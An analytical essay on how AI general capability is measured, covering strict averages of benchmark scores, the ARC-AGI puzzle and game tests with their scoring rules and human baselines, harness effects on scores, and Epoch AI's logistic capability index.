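Fourati's second application has no zero scores. He took 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's late-2025 evaluation, which compared its model Gemini 3 Pro with three others. The benchmarks include science questions, chart reading, programming and finding details in long documents. He gives a summary score only for Gemini 3 Pro, 67%, but reports that its curve was above the other models' curves at every setting. Readers can calculate the ordinary and harmonic means from the scores he lists.

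| Model | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean without MathArena Apex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 61.0 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 10.8 | 27.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 16.8 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 6.7 | 29.6 |

MathArena Apex is a set of very hard contest problems. Gemini 3 Pro scored 23.4% on it, and the other three models scored between 0.5% and 1.6%. Removing this one benchmark more than doubles the harmonic mean of each of those three. It also puts Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of GPT-5.1, which had led only because it scored 1.0% on the contest problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.5%.

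Most people would presumably score close to zero on those problems too, so a low score there isn't a capability gap. GPT-5.1 also scored 3.5% on a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, which probably is a capability gap. The generalised mean can't distinguish the two cases because it uses only the AI's scores, not how people score on the same tasks. A strict average therefore needs a human baseline even more than an ordinary average does.

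Technical problems with a test also do the most damage at low scores. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 23 reasoning tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and repairing a faulty table. They used the harmonic mean as their main score for much the same reason as Fourati, because a model can get a good ordinary average by excelling at a few tasks. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, has an ordinary average of 35, against 24 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their version of the harmonic mean puts Flash ahead, with 9.8 against 6.8 for R1.

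R1 had some very low scores, including two zeros. But when Kazemi and colleagues examined results worse than random guessing, they found that the models had mostly produced such long, deteriorating output that it contained no final answer. This is a fault, but it doesn't necessarily show that the models failed to understand the task.

Results in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) fit this explanation. On the same benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar ordinary accuracy (20.3% and 19.1%), but their harmonic means were 8.7 and 4.0. No answer could be extracted from 58% of GPT-OSS's outputs, compared with 4% of Llama's. This may explain some of the difference in harmonic means, but the comparison doesn't prove it.

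### Does the strict score match other hard tests?

Fourati offers some evidence for his measure from other benchmarks. GPT-4's summary score of 7% is much closer than its ordinary average of 27% to the 6% he reports for it on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. GPT-5 has a summary score of 24% and an ordinary average of 58%. Two versions of it scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize, so the summary score is again closer. He takes this to mean that his score better reflects how well a system's abilities hold up across different kinds of problem.

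The first comparison is not good evidence. The 6% belongs to GPT-4o, a later model than the GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored. It is also a harmonic mean, so he is comparing one strict average with another. GPT-4o's ordinary average on the same 23 tasks is about 23%, close to GPT-4's 27%. The 6% also depends on how Kazemi and colleagues handled zeros. They added 1 to every score, and if they had added 0.1 instead, GPT-4o would have scored 1%.

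The comparison with ARC-AGI-2 is better, since a score on that test is the share of puzzles solved. But the result depends on which test we pick. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, GPT-5 at its "High" setting scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1, the easier original. If Fourati had used the original, the ordinary average would have looked like the accurate one.

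The match also doesn't seem to have lasted. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 by December 2025. On 3 February 2026, ARC Prize's verified leaderboard listed the system from *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) at 72.9%. The strict score would have had to triple in about half a year to keep up.

It could not have done so without some progress on long-term storage. With Fourati's floor, a system that scores 0 on one ability and 100 on the other nine gets a summary score of 38%. So if GPT-5.2 Pro still had a 0 for storage, its summary score was at most 38% while it solved 54% of the puzzles. Nobody has published its ten scores, so we can't be sure its storage score was 0. Still, a system can evidently get much better at one kind of puzzle without becoming more balanced, and we never had a strong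 reason to expect the summary score and the puzzle score to agree.

### Do abilities depend on each other?

The argument for a strict measure is that abilities depend on each other, so a serious weakness in one limits what a system can do with the rest. Fourati cites Fry and Hale's research on how working memory and processing speed relate to reasoning in children. He also draws on engineering, where the weakest component can limit a whole machine. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that abilities are interdependent. Following a film, for example, takes sight, hearing and working memory, so being excellent at only two of them may not help much.

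I think this is right about many tasks, but it doesn't follow that the total should be strict. If a weak memory made a system worse at mathematics, its lower mathematics score would already bring down the ordinary average, and a strict average would penalise the same weakness twice. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics with a 0 for storage, so its missing memory didn't lower its score on those tests. A better version of the argument is that weak memory does its damage in long projects, which the scorecard doesn't include. But then we should test long projects directly, instead of choosing a value of p and hoping the total reflects that damage.

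Some studies have tested whether abilities go together in AI systems as they do in people. A 2024 study of 591 models and 12 tests by Ilić and Gignac found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. In a 2026 analysis of four benchmarks, Krakauer found that a single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived. He calls this preliminary, and four benchmarks are very few. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that one ability needs another, since a larger model trained on more data might be better at everything.

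There are also often other ways to do a task. A deaf person, for example, can follow a film with subtitles. Kazemi and colleagues saw a model do something similar when they lengthened the true-or-false expressions in a logic task to make it harder. The model did just as well as before because it had turned each expression into a line of Python, a programming language, which could be evaluated directly. To prevent this, the researchers replaced some of the words "true" and "false" with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa".

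*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports a newer example from exploratory runs. On one ARC-AGI-3 game, an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33 in its text-based version and 100 in a version with verification. Verification made no difference on most of the other games, where both versions scored 100.

These substitutes partly support both sides. A system that scores low on one ability can sometimes still complete a task that seems to require that ability. But the subtitles work only if someone writes them, and the Python trick was easy to block.

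The objection I find most convincing is that Fourati's formula would underrate some people with disabilities. Someone blind from birth might get full marks on every ability except vision, where she gets 0. Her ordinary average would be 90%, but her summary score under the formula would be 38%, only 14 points above GPT-5's. It would be absurd to conclude that she is little more than a third of the way to general intelligence. Fourati could rightly reply that blindness makes many tasks harder, but a measure of general intelligence shouldn't treat an impairment as a lack of intelligence.

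Someone who couldn't form any new memories would also get 38%. That person could still reason and hold a conversation, but would need far more help to hold a job or run a household. The formula gives both people the same score because it weights all ten abilities equally, so it doesn't matter which one is 0. Different weights could change this, but someone would have to decide which abilities are essential, because the strictness of the average doesn't determine that.

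### What a total can support

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that compensability is only one of several separate questions to ask about a total. Another is *commensurability*, or whether a 5-point difference, for example, means the same improvement on every component. Putting legal and mathematical scores on the same 0-to-100 scale doesn't ensure this, and neither does giving them equal weight. Strict averages such as the geometric mean, which compares scores by their ratios, also require a 0 to mean that the ability is completely absent, but this isn't always true in the AGI Score.

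Reynolds argues that whether one score should offset another depends on what the total is for. He gives an invented example of a law firm that wants AI-drafted memos on two kinds of employment question, with a lawyer checking each one. The firm will accept defects in at most 3% of the finished memos. Defects appear in 1 in 200 memos on termination clauses and 18 in 200 on notice periods, where two citations that lead nowhere get past the lawyers. Pooling the results gives a defect rate of 4.75%, which would rule out both uses, even though the termination memos are well within the limit. The firm also won't accept a bad citation, however good the other results are. It can make that a separate rule, which is clearer than relying on a strict average to enforce it.

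I don't think there is one correct value of p for general intelligence. An ordinary average may be fine for roughly describing how many of the tested abilities a system has. If someone's purpose requires a minimum level of memory, they should state that minimum and check whether the system meets it.

The last question is *projectibility*, or whether the result supports a claim about cases that nobody tested. Suppose a system passes tests in law, mathematics, programming and spatial reasoning. It may have general ability, or it may just be good at short, self-contained questions in familiar formats. Adding ten more subjects in the same format wouldn't help us decide which. We would need to change the format or test the kind of work the claim is about.

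Some companies made this sort of mistake when they advertised legal research tools as free of invented facts because the tools drew on trusted legal databases. In a study published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues tested two companies' tools and found invented or false content in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

A test designed for people may not predict the same things in AI. Reynolds cites a 2026 study in which Jung and colleagues gave language models psychological questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. The scores were related to each other much as the theories behind the questionnaires predicted, but they didn't correctly rank the models by how they behaved on matching tasks. For sexism and racism, models that scored as more biased on the questionnaires tended to behave in a less biased way on the tasks. These were tests of attitudes, so the result may not apply to tests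 of memory or reasoning, but it is a reason to check what those tests predict in AI too.

A better averaging formula can't replace that checking. GPT-5's 57%, 39% and 15% are all calculated correctly from the same ten scores, and none of them measures performance on tasks outside the tests. Fourati accepts much of this. He recommends reporting the ordinary average alongside stricter ones, and says that a system with a bottleneck in an essential ability can't be described as having achieved a given fraction of AGI, which would rule out reading his own 24% that way.

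A total could still be useful for prediction, even if it doesn't measure a single underlying ability. To show that it predicts how well AI systems manage long projects, for example, researchers would need totals and project results for many systems, but Hendrycks and colleagues have published totals for only two.

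## What do we learn from tests built only from tasks that machines fail?

A total such as the AGI Score needs results on every ability that its designers count as part of general intelligence. A *gap test*, which is a benchmark built from tasks that ordinary people can do and current AI systems cannot, needs only one kind of task. Its designers write many examples of that task and watch whether AI scores rise. The best-known gap tests are the three versions of ARC-AGI, short for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. On the two newer versions, AI scores went from almost zero to near the maximum within 18 months, so we can examine both what the low scores meant and what happened once they rose.

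### Why the tests measure learning

The series began with François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If two people learn an unfamiliar card game equally well, one in three rounds and the other in three hundred, the quicker learner shows more intelligence by this definition, unless she already knew a similar game.

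*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it grants that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may only measure aptitude for that class.

In 2024 Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, which now runs the tests. Its benchmark paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and calls that gap "definitionally a moving target". ARC Prize therefore expects to replace each test once AI systems master it.

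### Puzzles and games

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after". The solver has to work out from a few pairs the rule that turns the first grid into the second, then apply it to a new grid. General-purpose language models made little progress for five years, no matter how much text they were trained on. That changed in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned step by step before answering.

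ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. People spend about 300 seconds on each task, compared with 30 for each of the originals. Some tasks combine several rules, and others use shapes as symbols. In one public task, small coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes serve as a key. The solver has to recolour each larger shape to match the rectangle with the same number of holes.

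ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stresses that the games come with no stated rules or goals. They also contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so players can rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist, fall and collide. Quick reflexes don't help, because nothing moves until the player acts.

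In the game code-named cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern in the top-left corner. Nobody explains this, so the player has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. Eight of the 11 people who tried it in ARC Prize's study finished all six levels.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two leading models of spring 2026 failed the test. By its fourth move in one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key applying the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan. GPT-5.5 interpreted the game as a simulation of sand, or as the colour-filling puzzle Flood-It. Across 160 recorded attempts at the public games, Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea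 among several others without committing to it. The scores, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus, don't show this difference.

These recordings are probably the best argument for gap tests, because they give researchers something specific to fix. Researchers can still disagree about which ability is missing. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues in its subtitle that perception, not planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize thinks models can see the games well enough. It cites a test by researchers at Duke University in which a harness raised the score of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model still scored 0% with the same harness.

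### How the games become a score

For each level, the scoring rule compares the number of actions the AI took with a human baseline:

Level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here *h* is the baseline number of actions and *a* is the AI's number. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking between moves doesn't lower the score. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs three times as many gets 11%. An unfinished level scores 0. On the official leaderboard, ARC Prize stops a model when it has used five times the human number of actions.

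The 1.15 cap limits the reward for beating the baseline. The paper's text gives 115% as the highest possible level score, but its formula squares the ratio after capping it, which allows 132%. The difference rarely matters because a further cap applies to the whole game.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For a game with *n* levels, of which the AI finishes the first *k*:

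Game score = the smaller of
(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n) and
(1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Each *S* is a level score. The first fraction prevents an AI from making up for unfinished later levels by being very efficient on the early ones. The final result is the average over all games. The paper's example has five levels, but real games have more. According to *Schema* (2026), the 25 public games have 183 levels in total.

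For example, Opus 4.7 finished only level 1 of a seven-level game called ka59, taking 37 actions, and scored 2.04% for the game. The seven level weights add up to 28, so level 1 is worth at most 3.6%. Opus evidently got 57% of that, which implies a baseline of 28 actions. It also wrongly treated clicking as a way to teleport its character. This happened to work on level 1, but Opus kept clicking on level 2, where it needed to push and match shapes.

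ARC Prize squares the ratio to discourage brute force, since a system that tries everything will eventually find a solution. But the rule can give similar scores to very different players. In a six-level game, an AI that finishes every level with twice the baseline number of actions gets 25%, while one that matches the baseline on three levels and never finishes the fourth gets 29%. The forum user momom2 complains in *momom2's shortform* that the squaring and the weights make the score informative mainly for systems already close to the human level.

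### What "100% solvable by humans" means

To set the baselines, ARC Prize invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. ARC Prize did not select them for puzzle-solving skill. They played unfamiliar games for 90 minutes, with no instructions and one attempt at each game. They were paid about $130, plus $5 for every game they finished.

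About ten people tried each game. A game qualified for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level, and the designers revised or dropped the rest. The baseline for each level is the performance of the median player among those who completed it, or the slower of the middle two if an even number did.

ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the standard. It changed the rule because one lucky early choice could set a standard that other players had no fair chance of meeting. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

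The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person can finish them all. In ARC Prize's figures for the public games, players completed every level in 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. The private games, which determine the official scores, are harder.

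Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that people "reliably score >90%" on ARC-AGI-3. That is hard to reconcile with these figures, since a player who doesn't complete the last level of a six-level game can't score more than 71%. momom2 estimates from the paper's graphs that the average human score is between 40% and 80%.

The baseline also leaves out the people who got stuck. *VISTA* (2026) explains that AI GameStore, another game benchmark, instead takes the median score of everyone who played. ARC Prize's choice makes the standard more demanding, which matters for later claims that a machine has beaten it. But even if an average person scored only 40%, that would be 80 times the best AI score at launch, so the stricter standard alone doesn't explain the gap in the first results.

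### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

The best AI systems scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2% that December, and OpenAI reported a score of 95% in September 2026.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the highest score at launch was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the paper's April revision, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%. A model would get about that score by finishing the introductory level efficiently in one game out of ten and nothing else. Alberto reports that by July, Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. ARC Prize measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% later that month and Astra at 62.7% on 3 September.

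Some of this rise may come from practice instead of better learning, though we don't know how much. An AI that has practised on a million similar puzzles isn't learning efficiently when it solves the next one. Companies can have a model generate puzzles like those in the public set, solve them, and train on the correct solutions, millions of times over. ARC Prize believes that such practice raised scores on the first two tests. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which correctly used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning although nobody had told it the numbering or the name of the test.

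Competition entries show how well a system can do when it is prepared for a test. In December 2026, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), Yi-Chia Chen and the Fields Model Initiative won the ARC-AGI-2 prize with 91.25%, using open-source AI and no internet connection. Three other teams passed 85%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition systems in general as purpose-built for its tests. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, reports a score of 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 for a program with no neural network. It would be strange to rank these programs by their closeness to general intelligence, because a score on a gap test is evidence about generality only if nobody built or trained the system for that kind of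 task.

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to prevent such practice by giving the private games different mechanics from the public ones. Astra's high scores come from private games, which is a good reason to take the scores seriously. But ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't address whether OpenAI had trained it on other games of this general kind.

### Why Astra has two scores

A language model doesn't automatically retain its reasoning from earlier turns. The software that sends it each new frame of the game, called the harness, also controls what information it receives from those turns. ARC Prize's Standard harness passes on only the model's own notes, while the Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, using OpenAI's features.

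ARC Prize ran Astra with both, at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affects Astra's score. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. This suggests that the model could work out the games well enough, and that its main difficulty in the Standard harness was keeping track of what it had already learned. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

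OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was "puzzled" that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics yet do so badly at puzzle games. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of cd82, the game with the paint, but Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

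ARC Prize had reasons to distrust harnesses, and its official leaderboard originally excluded anything beyond a minimal interface. The Duke result showed that a harness can contain its designers' strategy for particular games, in which case the score partly measures human intelligence. But preserving a model's reasoning isn't a strategy for a particular game, and companies already offer it for ordinary work. ARC Prize had predicted that the best ideas from harnesses would end up in the companies' products. It now publishes results from both the minimal interface and harnesses, each with a label.

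The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what one model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is not meaningful. Constantin found that many reports, including one in her own publication, had compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

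The Provider Adapter seems fairer than the Standard harness for comparing AI with people. The people in San Francisco didn't have to write themselves a note after every move to remember what they had been thinking. A person who had to play under those conditions would probably do worse too, though ARC Prize may be right that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness anyway.

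ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, which let it write and run its own programs. Astra built a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting how guards would move. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

### Fewer actions than people

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to need fewer actions than AI systems, even after those systems learned to finish the games. But with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now thinks that leading models follow an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that understands a game plays it about as efficiently as a person.

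This result bears most directly on Chollet's definition, because the number of actions measures how much experience of the game a player needed. But it doesn't directly measure time or computing power, which the paper says an intelligent system should also use sparingly. The paper uses the action count as a proxy for all of these resources. Astra's run cost about $315 per game, compared with less than $13 per attempt for the human players. The players earned a bonus for finishing but nothing extra for using few actions, and staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes. Some might have wasted fewer actions if they had been paid to think longer.

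The count can't show whether Astra learns the games the way people do. Researchers could study this using *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which provides recordings of 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games, along with a collection of AI attempts for comparison.

### What a low first score leaves out

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Any benchmark that fits this description will start with low AI scores and high human scores, because its designers chose the tasks to produce that result.

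Suppose ordinary people can do 1,000 kinds of task. One machine fails at 20 of them and another fails at 900. If we test each machine only on the tasks it fails, both score 0%. We learn from these scores that each machine has a gap, but we can't tell that the first is much closer to people than the second.

The same selection can make later progress look larger than it is. Between March and September the best score with the Standard harness rose about 125-fold, but that doesn't mean AI became 125 times more general. A gap test concentrates on a weakness, so removing that weakness can raise the score a lot while other abilities barely change.

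momom2 described the comparison between people at 100% and machines below 1% as "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. This goes too far, since ARC Prize published its selection rules and human data, and the gap it found was large and real. The criticism is fairer when applied to how people used the numbers. The paper says that the official leaderboard should help the public sense how close models are to human-level intelligence, and a reader who saw 0.50% could easily take that score as a measure of the distance.

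These tests are better suited to refuting a claim of AGI than to supporting one. Under a strict definition, a single class of tasks that ordinary people can do and a machine can't is enough to rule out AGI, so a low score can refute the claim. ARC Prize used the test this way when it wrote, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." A high score doesn't support the claim that a machine is AGI, because the machine may have gaps that the test doesn't cover.

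### Moving the goalposts

People who think AI is already general naturally complain that each time a machine passes the test, the designers introduce a harder one, and the machine is still not considered AGI. They call this moving the goalposts.

ARC Prize replies that the tests are meant to change because the remaining gap changes. Its standard has stayed much the same since 2019, when Chollet defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it also warned that even a near-perfect score on such limited games would not prove AGI.

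That answers the charge of changing the definition after the fact. ARC Prize's publicity was less careful, though. The page that released the human data opens with "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human" and presents the data as proof that AGI is still missing: "This dataset is the receipt." Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* treated the test as an alarm. In that article, Chollet claimed only that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI.

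The complaint also raises a fair question about when the process would end. In December 2024, after o3's success on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI. That condition could be met, but it is hard to verify, because designers who can't think of such a task may just lack imagination.

We can also learn from how hard it is to find such tasks, and it may be getting harder. General-purpose models took about six years to score above 90% on ARC-AGI-1, about 16 months on ARC-AGI-2 and, if we accept results obtained with the Provider Adapter, less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. The tasks also take people longer, up from 30 seconds in the first version to a median of about eight minutes for a finished game in the third. To make the games, ARC Prize had to set up its own studio and test 414 candidates.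 Three versions from one organisation are a small sample, though, and someone looking outside grids and puzzles might be much quicker to find tasks that people do easily and machines fail.

ARC Prize doesn't seem to have announced a successor yet, but in its report on Astra it says it is considering how to test "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Recursive self-improvement means an AI system improving its own ability to improve itself. Case and Danger already use the name ARC-AGI-4 for a test of open-ended innovation and sketch how their program might approach it.

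ARC-AGI-3 still has some use for now, because the Standard harness leaves 37 points for improvement. The Provider Adapter leaves almost no room to show whether a newer model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra (the latest, according to thezvi's *AI #197*), learns better than its predecessor.

Testing the topics on ARC Prize's list would change the kind of test it runs. Two out of ten members of the public could finish each game in ARC-AGI-3, but hardly anyone produces important new inventions, and no one can redesign their own brain. A machine that failed at those things might fall short of the best human researchers, or of superintelligence, and still be able to do everything that the people who played the games in San Francisco can do.

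## What does a composite index of many benchmarks measure, and where do people fall on it?

A gap test measures one weakness and stops being useful soon after machines overcome it. A *composite index* combines a system's results on many benchmarks into one number. It can last longer because its makers can add new tests as models master the old ones. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

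Ho and colleagues had to compare AI models that mostly hadn't been tested on the same benchmarks. Older models were tested on benchmarks that would be trivial for newer ones, and nobody goes back to test a 2023 model on the hardest mathematics of 2026. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. With so many scores missing, an ordinary average would mostly favor models that had been tested on easy benchmarks.

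### A capability, a difficulty and a slope

The index gives every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, α. The expected score is a logistic function of the difference between capability and difficulty:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As its capability rises, its expected score follows an S-shaped curve towards 100%, and the benchmark's slope determines how steep that curve is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the original ARC-AGI puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more capability points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

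Overlapping results let us place models and tests on one scale. Suppose there are three models and two tests, both tests have a slope of 0.1, and we fix the middle model's capability at 140.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | Not taken | 120 |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% | 140 (fixed) |
| New model | Not taken | 73% | 160 |

With this slope, a score of 88% means a model is 20 points above the test's difficulty, so the easy test has a difficulty of 120. The old model scored 50% on it, so its capability is also 120. A score of 27% means a model is 10 points below the difficulty, which puts the hard test at 150. The new model's 73% means it is 10 points above that, at 160. The old and new models are therefore 40 points apart, even though they have no test in common. We can also predict that the new model would score about 98% on the easy test, and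 check the prediction by running it.

The example is easy only because it assumes the slopes. Estimating them too would take more than four scores, so the real index needs far more overlap. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Epoch's current version uses Bayesian statistics instead, which gives a range of plausible values for each model as well as a single estimate.

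### Why a saturated test barely moves the index

If a model gains 5 points of capability and the slope is 0.1, its expected score rises from 50% to 62% on a test that matches its original level, but only from 95% to about 97% on an easier test. A few badly written questions could hide the smaller change.

For a single pass-or-fail question, we can calculate how much the result tells us about capability. If *p* is the probability of passing, each extra point of capability raises the expected result by α × p(1 − p). The variance of the result, which measures how much it varies by chance, is p(1 − p). Statisticians define the information in the result as the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

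Information = α² × p(1 − p)

| Chance of passing | p(1 − p) | Questions needed to match one at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |

Epoch works with scores on whole benchmarks, not single questions, but in its current model it also assumes that the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), so roughly the same discount applies. In the original version, it treated errors as equally large at every score, which discounted easy tests even more, by a factor of about 28 at a score of 95%.

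A plain average doesn't discount easy tests the way the index does. If a model scores 50% on one test and we add another on which it scores 95%, its average rises to 72.5% although the model hasn't changed. Its capability on the index should stay about the same, because the index assigns the new test a difficulty about 29 points below the model's level. The added result also makes the capability estimate slightly more precise.

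The formula assumes that a strong enough model will score 100%, but Ho and colleagues point out that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below that. If wrong answer keys cap every strong model at 95%, the formula places all of them 29 points above the test's difficulty, even those that are really 60 points above it.

The discount also applies at the low end of the curve, which matters for gap tests. A score of 0.5%, the best on ARC-AGI-3 soon after its launch, gives a p(1 − p) of only 0.005. The index is good at separating models on tasks where they partly succeed, but a test with scores this low would have had almost no influence on a model's place on the index until models began to pass it. Ho and colleagues add that the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores on them are still close to zero.

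### A scale without a zero

The highest score on the index has risen steadily. These figures come from Epoch AI, which published Astra's separately in September 2026. The ranges are 90% intervals.

| Model | Released | Index | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
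| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, frontier scores have risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without step-by-step reasoning. Scores shift slightly whenever Epoch adds data and recalculates, so a difference of a point or two between models means very little.

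Epoch chose two of the values itself, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every C and D wouldn't change any predicted score. Doubling them all and halving the slopes wouldn't either. The data therefore can't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are.

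For this reason we can't say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The original paper set zero at the difficulty of a common-sense test called WinoGrande, and on that scale GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, a difference of 46%. Neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the absolute values "meaningless by themselves". The scale also has no top, so it can't show what fraction of the way to AGI a model has come.

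Differences between models' scores are meaningful, and Ho and colleagues suggest judging them against the gaps between familiar pairs of models. The step from GPT-5 to Astra is 17 points, about 70% of the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also compared capability scores with the *time horizon* measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, on its own. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. That gives the units some practical meaning, but METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a longer time horizon doesn't establish a human level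 on the index.

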